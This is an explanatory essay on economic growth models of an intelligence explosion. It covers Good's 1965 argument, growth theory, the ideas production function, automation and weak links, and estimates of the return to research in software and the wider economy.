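# Economic growth models of an intelligence explosion, and productivity as a measure of intelligence

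## The intelligence explosion argument and the growth theory it draws on

An intelligence explosion is a sustained period in which the intelligence of AI systems grows at a rising rate because AI improves AI. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. For decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, computer scientists and futurists. Economists began studying it in earnest in the late 2010s using growth theory, the branch of economics concerned with why output rises over the long run and what would make it rise faster. Growth theory has no variable for intelligence. The quantity that grows in its equations is usually a productivity, meaning output per unit of some input. The models can therefore describe acceleration quite precisely while leaving it unclear whether intelligence is what accelerates.

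### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

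Good's argument takes up little more than that one paragraph in a long paper mostly about neural circuitry and the nature of meaning, but he also considered the economics. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine only as clever as a person was not worth building, because people already have a simpler way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess about returns, meaning how much more intelligence extra money buys, and every later model of the process needs a guess of this kind. Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, so Good suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million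 times as much, though he admitted that its value might be negative.

The argument makes three claims: that machines can have more or less of a quantity called intelligence, that its growth accelerates, and that the acceleration lasts long enough for machines to become far more intelligent than people. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) separates these claims in its critique of the longer versions of the argument by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

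Any of these can hold without the others. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) describes a case in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year and eventually passes the human level. The overtaking would look sudden because people are bad at noticing differences among minds much duller than their own, but the growth would not accelerate. Growth can also speed up for a time and then stop. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations' 2019 projections instead showed it levelling off at around 11 billion.

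### What counts as acceleration

Whether something accelerates depends on how you measure its growth. The absolute growth rate is the amount added per year, and the relative growth rate is the percentage added per year. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 3 has a steady absolute rate, while one that goes 1, 2, 4 has a steady relative rate and a rising absolute rate.

The table shows three paths for a quantity A. Each starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year. The rate at which A changes is written dA/dt.

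| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Relative growth rate by year 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | down to 5% |
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.1 · A | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | still 10% |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.1 · A² | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | up to 1,000% |

At year 10 the hyperbolic path goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) treats all three paths as members of one family, in which the rate of change is proportional to A raised to some power. The power is 0 for the linear path, 1 for the exponential and 2 for this hyperbola. Any power above 1 eventually produces a singularity, though with the numbers in the table a power of 1.01 would take a thousand years.

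Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity, it must stop being accurate before that date. He also points out that growth can be faster than any exponential without having a singularity. For example, if the rate of change of A is proportional to A times its logarithm, A grows doubly exponentially but is finite at every date.

The relative growth rate is a more useful test of an explosion than the absolute rate. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, and it can be very rapid. For example, something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty. But if absolute acceleration were enough, a savings account at fixed interest would count as an explosion, and so would computer chips during the decades of Moore's law, when hardware capacity doubled regularly.

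Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their definition on it. In their terms, a quantity shows self-sustaining acceleration if its relative growth rate is higher at higher levels of the quantity, while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. The condition about outside inputs matters because growth in those inputs could also speed up progress. They cite Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so if AI progress sped up over those years, hiring alone might explain it. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is much narrower than what Good had in mind.

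The test is harder to apply to intelligence, because a percentage growth rate makes sense only for something that can meaningfully double. The number of chairs or chips can double, but it is much less obvious what it would mean for a mind to be twice as intelligent as it was last year.

### Output, inputs and productivity

Economists describe production with a formula, the production function:

Y = F(A, K, L)

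Y is output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and, for AI, chips. L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which covers everything people know about turning capital and labour into output.

Suppose a workshop where 100 workers with 100 machines make 100 chairs a day has the production function Y = A · √(K · L), with A equal to 1. If the owner quadruples the workers to 400 but buys no machines, output only doubles, to 200 chairs. Economists call this diminishing returns to one input. The average product of labour, which is output per worker, falls from 1 chair to half a chair. The marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker, was already below the average when there were 100 workers, since the 101st would have added about half a chair. An elasticity measures this kind of response in percentages. Here 1 per cent more workers gives about 0.5 per cent more chairs,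 so the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.5.

"Productivity" in everyday use mostly means the average product of labour, which can be misleading because it depends on what workers have to work with. If the workshop's 100 workers are given 400 machines, output doubles to 200 chairs and output per worker also doubles, even though the workers have learned nothing and the technology has not changed.

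Total factor productivity is an attempt to strip that out. Suppose that next year the workshop has 10 per cent more machines and 10 per cent more workers, and makes 21 per cent more chairs. The extra inputs account for a rise of 10 per cent, and economists attribute the remaining factor of 1.1 to A. Nobody observes A directly. It is the residual left after statisticians have counted the inputs, so it includes better methods, but also uncounted skill and counting errors.

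The last concept is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the workshop keeps its 100 workers and acquires 10,000 machines. The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of one, and it gives an output of 1,000 chairs. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weight on both inputs, output is about 3,000 chairs, and the machines could make some chairs without any workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 198 chairs. Even a million machines would not raise it above 200, because the 100 workers are the bottleneck.

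When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output, however abundant the other becomes. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about the effect of this limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two positions in its survey of the literature. The economists Jones and Tonetti hold that when the elasticity between tasks is below one, slow-improving human labour holds growth back. Davidson and co-authors find that explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

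### Where new technology comes from

In the workshop example A simply went up. To model an intelligence explosion one needs an account of what pushes it up, and most of the recent models borrow theirs from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Its central equation is the ideas production function:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the pace of technological progress. L now stands for research labour only, the people (or machines) looking for new ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is at most one, describes researchers stepping on each other's toes. When it is below one, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β, which is above zero, describes the fishing-out of ideas. Researchers find the easy ones first, so each further percentage gain in technology takes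 more research than the last.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the equation to technology across the economy, taking A to be total factor productivity and setting λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With these values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate of technology by 68 per cent. Doubling the level of technology, with the same number of researchers, cuts the growth rate to about a fifth of what it was, and restoring it would take around nine times as many researchers. These values look pessimistic, and AI research need not share them, but it clearly has some fishing-out too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both were easy gains for AI developers, but each discovery could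 be made only once.

Good's argument has no counterpart to β. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once better machines could design better machines. That claim was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that progress will slow if improvements get harder to find faster than the designers improve. In the equation, when AI systems do the research, L rises with A instead of depending on how many people there are to hire. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

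### Compute and its three uses

AI research needs a great deal of capital, and most of the capital that matters is computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to create models, experimental compute to test which ideas work, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that are doing research themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only about 10 per cent into final training runs. They found no public figures for what AI companies spend on inference for research.

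The three uses of compute play different economic roles. More training compute makes a more capable model. Experimental compute serves as laboratory equipment. Inference compute determines how many copies of a model can work at once, so although a chip is capital, a chip running an AI researcher supplies labour. "Fixed compute" can mean different things in different papers. In Tadepalli's model, compute refers only to inference, and he warns that his conditions for an explosion therefore leave out any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

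Compute is also used to measure progress in software. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that took 1,000 chips last year takes 250 this year, efficiency has quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. When economists apply the ideas production function to AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. The workshop example used the same letter, but here A is no longer a residual in the output of a whole economy.

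### Four things that could explode

Writers have written about an explosion in economic output, research labour, algorithmic efficiency and intelligence, which are four different quantities.

Economic output can grow much faster without any gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes Good's thesis from a general economic speedup, using the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of human brains. In this model, firms can copy skilled workers as fast as they can buy hardware, and the economy doubles in a matter of months, but no agent is smarter than existing humans.

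The supply of research labour can take off in the same way. Modellers usually count it in researcher-equivalents, the number of human researchers whose work an AI workforce could replace. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and then a better algorithm halves the compute each one needs. The same chips can now run 2,000, though none of them is cleverer than before. Ord observes that several of the recent models work this way, with labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, and says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion".

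How much this matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for less ability. In the standard ideas production function, they can. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and that seems right.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to intelligence, since a developer can use the savings for a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. But inferring growth in intelligence from growth in efficiency requires an extra premise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, which they say implies at least explosive growth in the number of AIs. They add in a footnote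 that it would also imply explosive growth in the AIs' intelligence if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute rises. Algorithmic efficiency can also grow without a similar rise in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that becomes excellent at optimising algorithms but improves much less at the broad range of work in the rest of the economy.

Ord does think that the labour models tell us something about intelligence. An explosively growing AI workforce could always put some of its effort into making smarter systems instead of cheaper ones, and presumably would if that were the better use of the effort, so he regards a model of efficiency alone as something of a lower bound. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a moderate amount of research effort can produce smarter systems. Good guessed as much in 1965, and a model of efficiency alone leaves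 it out. We therefore need to ask of the growth models when growth in one of these four quantities is evidence of growth in another.

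## What happens to growth when capital can replace labour

An economy can grow by investing part of its output in machines that produce more. If the machines need workers to run them, this growth eventually runs out because the number of workers is limited, but it need not run out if machines can do the workers' jobs too. Economists who model AI's effect on growth mostly start from this difference.

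### Growth with and without workers

In the workshop with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, machines need workers. With labour fixed at 1 and output in suitable units, its production function is:

Y = 1 / (1/K + 1/L)

Output is 0.5 with one unit of capital, and the shortage of workers keeps it below 1 however many machines there are. Because machines wear out, output would stop growing well below that limit. If the economy saves 30 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its machines each year, capital stops growing at five units. Output is then 0.83, and the 0.25 saved each year is just enough to replace the machines that wear out.

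Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, and that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output by itself, so Y = 0.5 · K. (The workers could still add something, but it would be a fixed amount that soon hardly mattered.) The growth rate is the saving share times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10% a year

Output doubles about every seven years, without limit. The growth rate stays constant because nothing in that sum changes as capital accumulates. For growth to speed up, output per unit of capital has to rise, which requires better technology. The last row of the table adds this improvement, with output per unit of capital starting at 0.5 and rising by 2 per cent a year.

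| Economy | Output, year 0 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Growth rate, year 0 | Growth rate, year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Machines replace workers | 0.5 | 1.36 | 6.1 | 74 | 10% | 10% |
| Machines replace workers and technology improves | 0.5 | 1.95 | 31 | 44,000 | 12% | 38% |

The acceleration in the last row comes from outside the economy, so it is not self-sustaining. It would be self-sustaining only if a bigger economy also improved its technology faster.

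### Hanson's machine intelligence

Around the turn of the century, Robin Hanson quantified the replacement of workers by computers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He took a standard growth model with workers, ordinary computers and other capital, and let computers count as workers once they were cheap enough. To keep his estimate conservative, he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens, and that doubling every input less than doubles output.

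In his main example, the elasticity of output is 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of about 35 per cent a year. While people do all the labour, growth is:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines do it, labour's 0.25 moves from an input that grows with the human population to one that gets cheaper by 35 per cent a year:

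(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The economy goes from doubling every 16 years to every 18 months. In the formula for the growth rate, the numerator is about five times as large, and the denominator is half what it was because the economy can now build its own workers. If a few jobs remain open only to people, say because customers like being served by a human, the doubling time is 27 months.

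Human wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices, since employers can always buy a machine instead. People could still get richer if they own the machines. The number of machines grows much faster than output, so each has less and less to consume. Hanson calls this an "intelligence population explosion".

Growth in this model makes one big jump and then stays at its new rate. Hanson gets continual acceleration only in a variant with learning by doing, where technology improves with production experience. In that variant, lowering labour's elasticity from 0.25 to 0.24 makes steady growth impossible. Because the variant starts so close to this threshold, it is not a very reliable guide to where the threshold lies. Comparing the two versions still shows that replacing workers makes growth fast, while whether growth keeps accelerating depends on what happens to technology.

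Hanson also cited his own extrapolation from economic history, in which the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, but this has not happened.

### Automating one task at a time

Hanson's simplest model treats labour as a single job that machines either can or cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) instead divides production into many tasks. Machines substitute perfectly for workers in the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity below one, so no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another.

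In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that are hard to improve take up more and more of it. This Baumol effect occurs because prices fall sharply where productivity rises fast, and people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. The first economy in the table above shows the same effect. With one unit of capital, half of all income in a competitive market goes to the machines and half to the workers. With five units, only a sixth goes to the machines, because workers are now scarce relative to machines.

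Aghion and his co-authors simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at about 2 per cent a year, so almost everything could be automated with little visible change in the growth statistics. About two thirds of income still goes to labour. The same number of workers are spread over fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. Output grows because these are the tasks that limit it.

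That result holds only if machines spread to new tasks without getting better at the old ones. If tractors and computers also improve, Aghion and colleagues find that the growth rate, capital's share of income, or both tend to rise over time. If automation is fast enough compared with investment, capital's share rises to 100 per cent, and the economy behaves as in the second row of the table.

They set the elasticity between tasks below one because an elasticity above one in research would make people unnecessary even with no further automation, and would let ordinary capital accumulation send incomes to infinity at a definite date. Economies have accumulated capital for centuries without this happening, so an elasticity below one is the natural assumption for the past. It is less obviously right for a future in which one kind of machine can learn most tasks.

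### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "singularity". In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

If machines do every task in the production of goods and technology keeps improving at a constant rate, the result is a Type I explosion (the last row of the table). If machines also do all research, a Type II explosion can follow, because more capital produces more ideas and those ideas make it easier to accumulate capital. This requires that discoveries, on balance, make later discoveries easier. If the elasticity between tasks is exactly one, full automation is not necessary. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and the singularity occurs as long as output responds strongly enough to better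 technology.

Growth could still be limited if some essential tasks are never automated. Good ideas may also be running out, and better researchers do not increase the number left to find. There may be physical limits too. Between 1943 and 2016 the fastest computers became about a hundred billion times faster, while power plants improved modestly. Power plants are also subject to Carnot's theorem, which caps the efficiency of any engine that turns heat into work. If output depends on both computers and power plants, the power plants eventually limit growth more. This applies even if the machines are superintelligent, because the bottleneck can be something other than human labour.

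A less familiar worry is that automating research could weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second step that needs human researchers. If machines do the first step so quickly that every product is obsolete almost immediately, nobody earns anything from the second step, and innovation could slow down or stop.

### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were about to explode because capital was replacing labour, some signs should appear in economic statistics first. Nordhaus (2017) identified these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and looked for them in US data.

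Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which improves every year. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below one, information capital becomes so cheap that its share of income dwindles, and its progress eventually makes no difference to growth. If it is above one, information capital's share rises until labour's is tiny. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

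He ran six tests, with data that ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and the data cannot settle on which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
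| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Poor measurement hides fast productivity growth | No broad surge in industries that use IT | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. For information capital, he estimated that it would take more than a century. He found no sign of acceleration in consumer spending either. The goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of household budgets, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage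 points a year.

The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2015, but weaker evidence about the future. Nordhaus projected trends in straight lines, while the theory he was testing predicts that they curve upwards. The data were also least informative about the elasticity, which matters most. As he notes, the elasticity need not be constant, and a machine that can learn most jobs would change it.

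Later figures do not show a turn so far, though they do not exactly continue Nordhaus's series. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) charts IT's share of US value added from 1985 to 2025, which was a few per cent throughout. Computers spread everywhere, but they became so cheap that their share of the economy remained small. Jones's simulations appear to start from a capital share of about 38 per cent, whereas Nordhaus's projection implies roughly 40 per cent in 2015 and another five points by now. The two may count capital income differently, but the trend does not appear to have continued. Average income per person in the United States is still close to the path of 2 per cent annual growth that it has followed for about 150 years.

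### How likely is explosive growth?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments on both sides. It defines explosive growth as a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes recoveries from disasters. This definition concerns the speed of growth, whereas the two types described by Aghion et al. concern acceleration. Hanson's economy, which grows at a steady 45 per cent, therefore meets only Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

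Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument for explosive growth combines machine workers with improving technology. If AI can do all labour, the economy can increase every input by investing, and it can also invest in research. Growth then accelerates if the elasticity of output with respect to capital, plus the ratio λ/β from the ideas production function, exceeds one. They use an estimate of 0.32 for that ratio in the US economy, close to the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so the elasticity for capital only needs to exceed 0.68. If doubling the machines doubles output, the elasticity is one, and the condition holds easily. Ideas can therefore get harder to find quite quickly without preventing acceleration, as long as the economy reinvests its growing output in machines and research.

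The second argument does not require technological progress. Suppose an AI that replaces one worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they estimate at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That costs about $15,000 at the hardware prices they use. They calculate that the economy can then grow by more than 30 per cent a year if it saves at least a fifth of its income, an ordinary saving rate. This is the same case as the second row of the table, with better numbers.

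This result depends heavily on the guess about the brain's computing power. In the formula, if an AI worker needed ten times as much hardware at the same price, the economy would have to save its entire income to reach 30 per cent growth. Cheaper chips or better algorithms would help, but the argument would then depend on technological progress again.

A burst of automation, in which AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, could also make output rise fast enough to count as explosive, though perhaps only for a while.

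Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including that governments could restrict AI, land and energy are hard to expand quickly, developers may fail to make AI systems do what people want, automation may be slow, and people may prefer goods and services made by other people. They think many of these objections lack numbers. Limits on land or energy, for example, matter only if they keep growth below 30 per cent. They take regulation more seriously, but note that it would probably need lasting coordination between countries with strong reasons to defect.

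They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. Economists have only tested these models on economies that grew by a few per cent a year, and explosive growth would be ten times faster.

### The argument over weak links

Existing models cover the theoretical possibilities fairly well. A review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which Erdil and Besiroglu draw on, collects models whose outcomes range from a moderate speedup in growth to infinite output in finite time. The current debate is largely about how long the tasks that machines do badly will hold back the rest of the economy.

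Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. In his 2026 paper, he accepts that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. As a comparison, he notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which problem to give it.

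He also gives a simple estimate of how much weak links limit growth. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more extreme case from the published article, in which GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the inputs to the economy.

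If half the economy becomes infinitely productive and the other half does not change, the gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between them. An elasticity of 0.2 gives a gain of only 19 per cent, but at 0.5 output would double, and at 0.8 it would rise sixteenfold. A reader who finds 19 per cent implausibly small is disputing the assumed elasticity of 0.2. The choice matters much less if only software becomes infinitely productive, as the gain is half a per cent at an elasticity of 0.2 and 2 per cent at 0.5. These figures leave out any effect on research, so they describe a one-off gain, not the growth rate afterwards.

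In a fuller model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They fit the model to the history of US automation and find that growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but remarkably slowly. In one version, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. If machines eventually do every task, income still goes to infinity, in about two centuries according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). If people keep some tasks for ever, growth slows in the long run.

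The slow version assumes that AI continues automation at about its earlier pace. Jones also simulates a world in which the rapid improvement of computer chips spreads to all machines, and growth in that simulation reaches 13 per cent a year by the mid-2050s at the latest. The same model, with the same weak links, can produce either a barely visible acceleration or an economy unlike any in history.

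Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the emphasis on elasticity. It argues that once general-purpose robots can do the remaining human tasks, people will no longer be the weak links, so how badly they hold back the economy will no longer matter. On this view, the forecast should depend on how quickly tasks move from people to machines, which is about 2 per cent a year in the Jones and Tonetti model, though their data are too old to show whether AI has changed that rate.

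Jones and Tonetti's argument seems open to challenge here. Their elasticity matters a great deal while people do some of the work, but full automation would end the particular bottleneck they measured. The historical rate of automation is also a weak basis for predicting a technology that learns new tasks without a new machine for each one. However, this objection goes a little too far, because replacing every worker would not remove the slowest power plant or create more land, and those can also limit output when the elasticity is low.

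### Intelligence in the models

None of these models requires a measure of how intelligent a machine is. In Hanson's first model, a machine is either intelligent enough to replace a worker or it is not, and the number of machines that can replace workers then grows. His most detailed version has a parameter for how important "intelligence" is, but it describes jobs rather than machines. Erdil and Besiroglu need the cost of an AI that can do one person's work. Nordhaus tracks computing power and its share of the economy, and he warns that computing speed does not easily translate into human intelligence. In the task models, progress means that machines do more tasks or do them more cheaply.

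Aghion and colleagues come closest to an exception. They split tasks into physical and cognitive ones, and define the level of intelligence as productivity at the cognitive tasks. An AI that works on improving itself then raises this productivity according to:

dA/dt = A^(1+ω)

Here A stands for cognitive productivity only. If ω is above zero, A reaches infinity in finite time, but output may not. If physical tasks are essential and their productivity does not improve, an infinitely intelligent machine may have only a modest direct effect on the economy. For output to explode too, the machine must be able to find ways to make physical work ever more productive.

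This gives the model a quantity called intelligence that can explode separately from output. But the equation would be the same if A rose because developers made an AI of fixed ability cheaper to run, so that it did more cognitive work for the same money. The claim that the machine becomes more intelligent therefore comes from the definition, not from the mathematics.

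## Growth when AI does the research that improves AI

In Aghion and colleagues' equation for self-improving AI, dA/dt = A^(1+ω), growth accelerates if ω is above zero, but nothing in the equation implies that it is. The ideas production function is more useful because it breaks ω down into two exponents that economists can try to measure. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency.

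### When progress speeds up

Suppose that a fixed number of people do the research. Dividing the ideas production function by A gives the relative growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

L is constant and β is above zero, so the growth rate falls as A rises, but it never reaches zero. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

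Now suppose that AI does all the research. Labour is then compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so L = C · A in suitable units. Putting this into the ideas production function gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

So ω is λ − β. With compute fixed, the relative growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A exactly when λ > β. Economists usually express this through the return to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one, because a doubling of research effort then produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and therefore more than one doubling of AI labour.

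Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too. Some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work, so this speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.6, or 52 per cent. But research has also become 41 per cent harder. On balance progress is about 7 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. The doubling times shrink by the same factor each time, and their sum is finite:

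1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + 0.81 + … ≈ 15

If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. With the two values swapped, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

The table gives the time to reach various levels of efficiency if the first doubling takes one year.

| Who does the research | λ | β | r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Billionfold gain |
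|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 75 years | 2,500 years | 79,000 years |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 14 years | 42 years | 98 years |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 years | 11 years | 13 years |

When r is below one, progress with AI researchers slows down, but far less than it does with a fixed human staff. The table also shows that it would be hard to tell early on whether r is above or below one, because progress would be very fast in both cases. After five years, efficiency is up about 59-fold with r at 1.2 and about 21-fold with r at 0.83.

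### Harder ideas do not settle the question

A common objection to the intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In the equation, this means β is well above zero.

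When the number of researchers is fixed, progress slows down if ideas get harder to find at all (β above zero). When AI does the research, progress slows down only if β is larger than λ. In the example with r at 1.2, ideas get 41 per cent harder to find with every doubling, but progress still accelerates.

The objection holds where ideas get harder to find fast enough. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors set λ at one and estimated β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. If AI did all the research behind US productivity, with fixed compute and no other feedback, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth in the whole economy therefore also relies on reinvesting output in machines. An explosion in AI software depends on the value of r in software, which could be quite different.

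### Estimates of the return to research

Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research inputs gives a quick estimate of r, because the ideas production function implies that technology grows r times as fast as the inputs when both grow at steady rates. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research inputs by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record both its progress and their tests in detail. They measured efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains, and research effort by counting the tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and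 testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. Fitting a model to the whole history, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives an r of only 0.83.

For four other kinds of software, they had just one figure for progress, an average doubling time over several years. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field, started from very vague assumptions about λ and β, and updated those assumptions using the doubling time.

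| Field | Average doubling time of efficiency | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fuller method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | – | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | – | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
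| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability, and all except the one for SAT solvers include values both above and below one. The SAT solver estimate has the weakest data. Its doubling time is based on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The chess estimate has the best data and is below one, but the difference is not statistically significant. So software research looks much more productive than research in the economy as a whole, but these estimates do not show whether r is above or below one.

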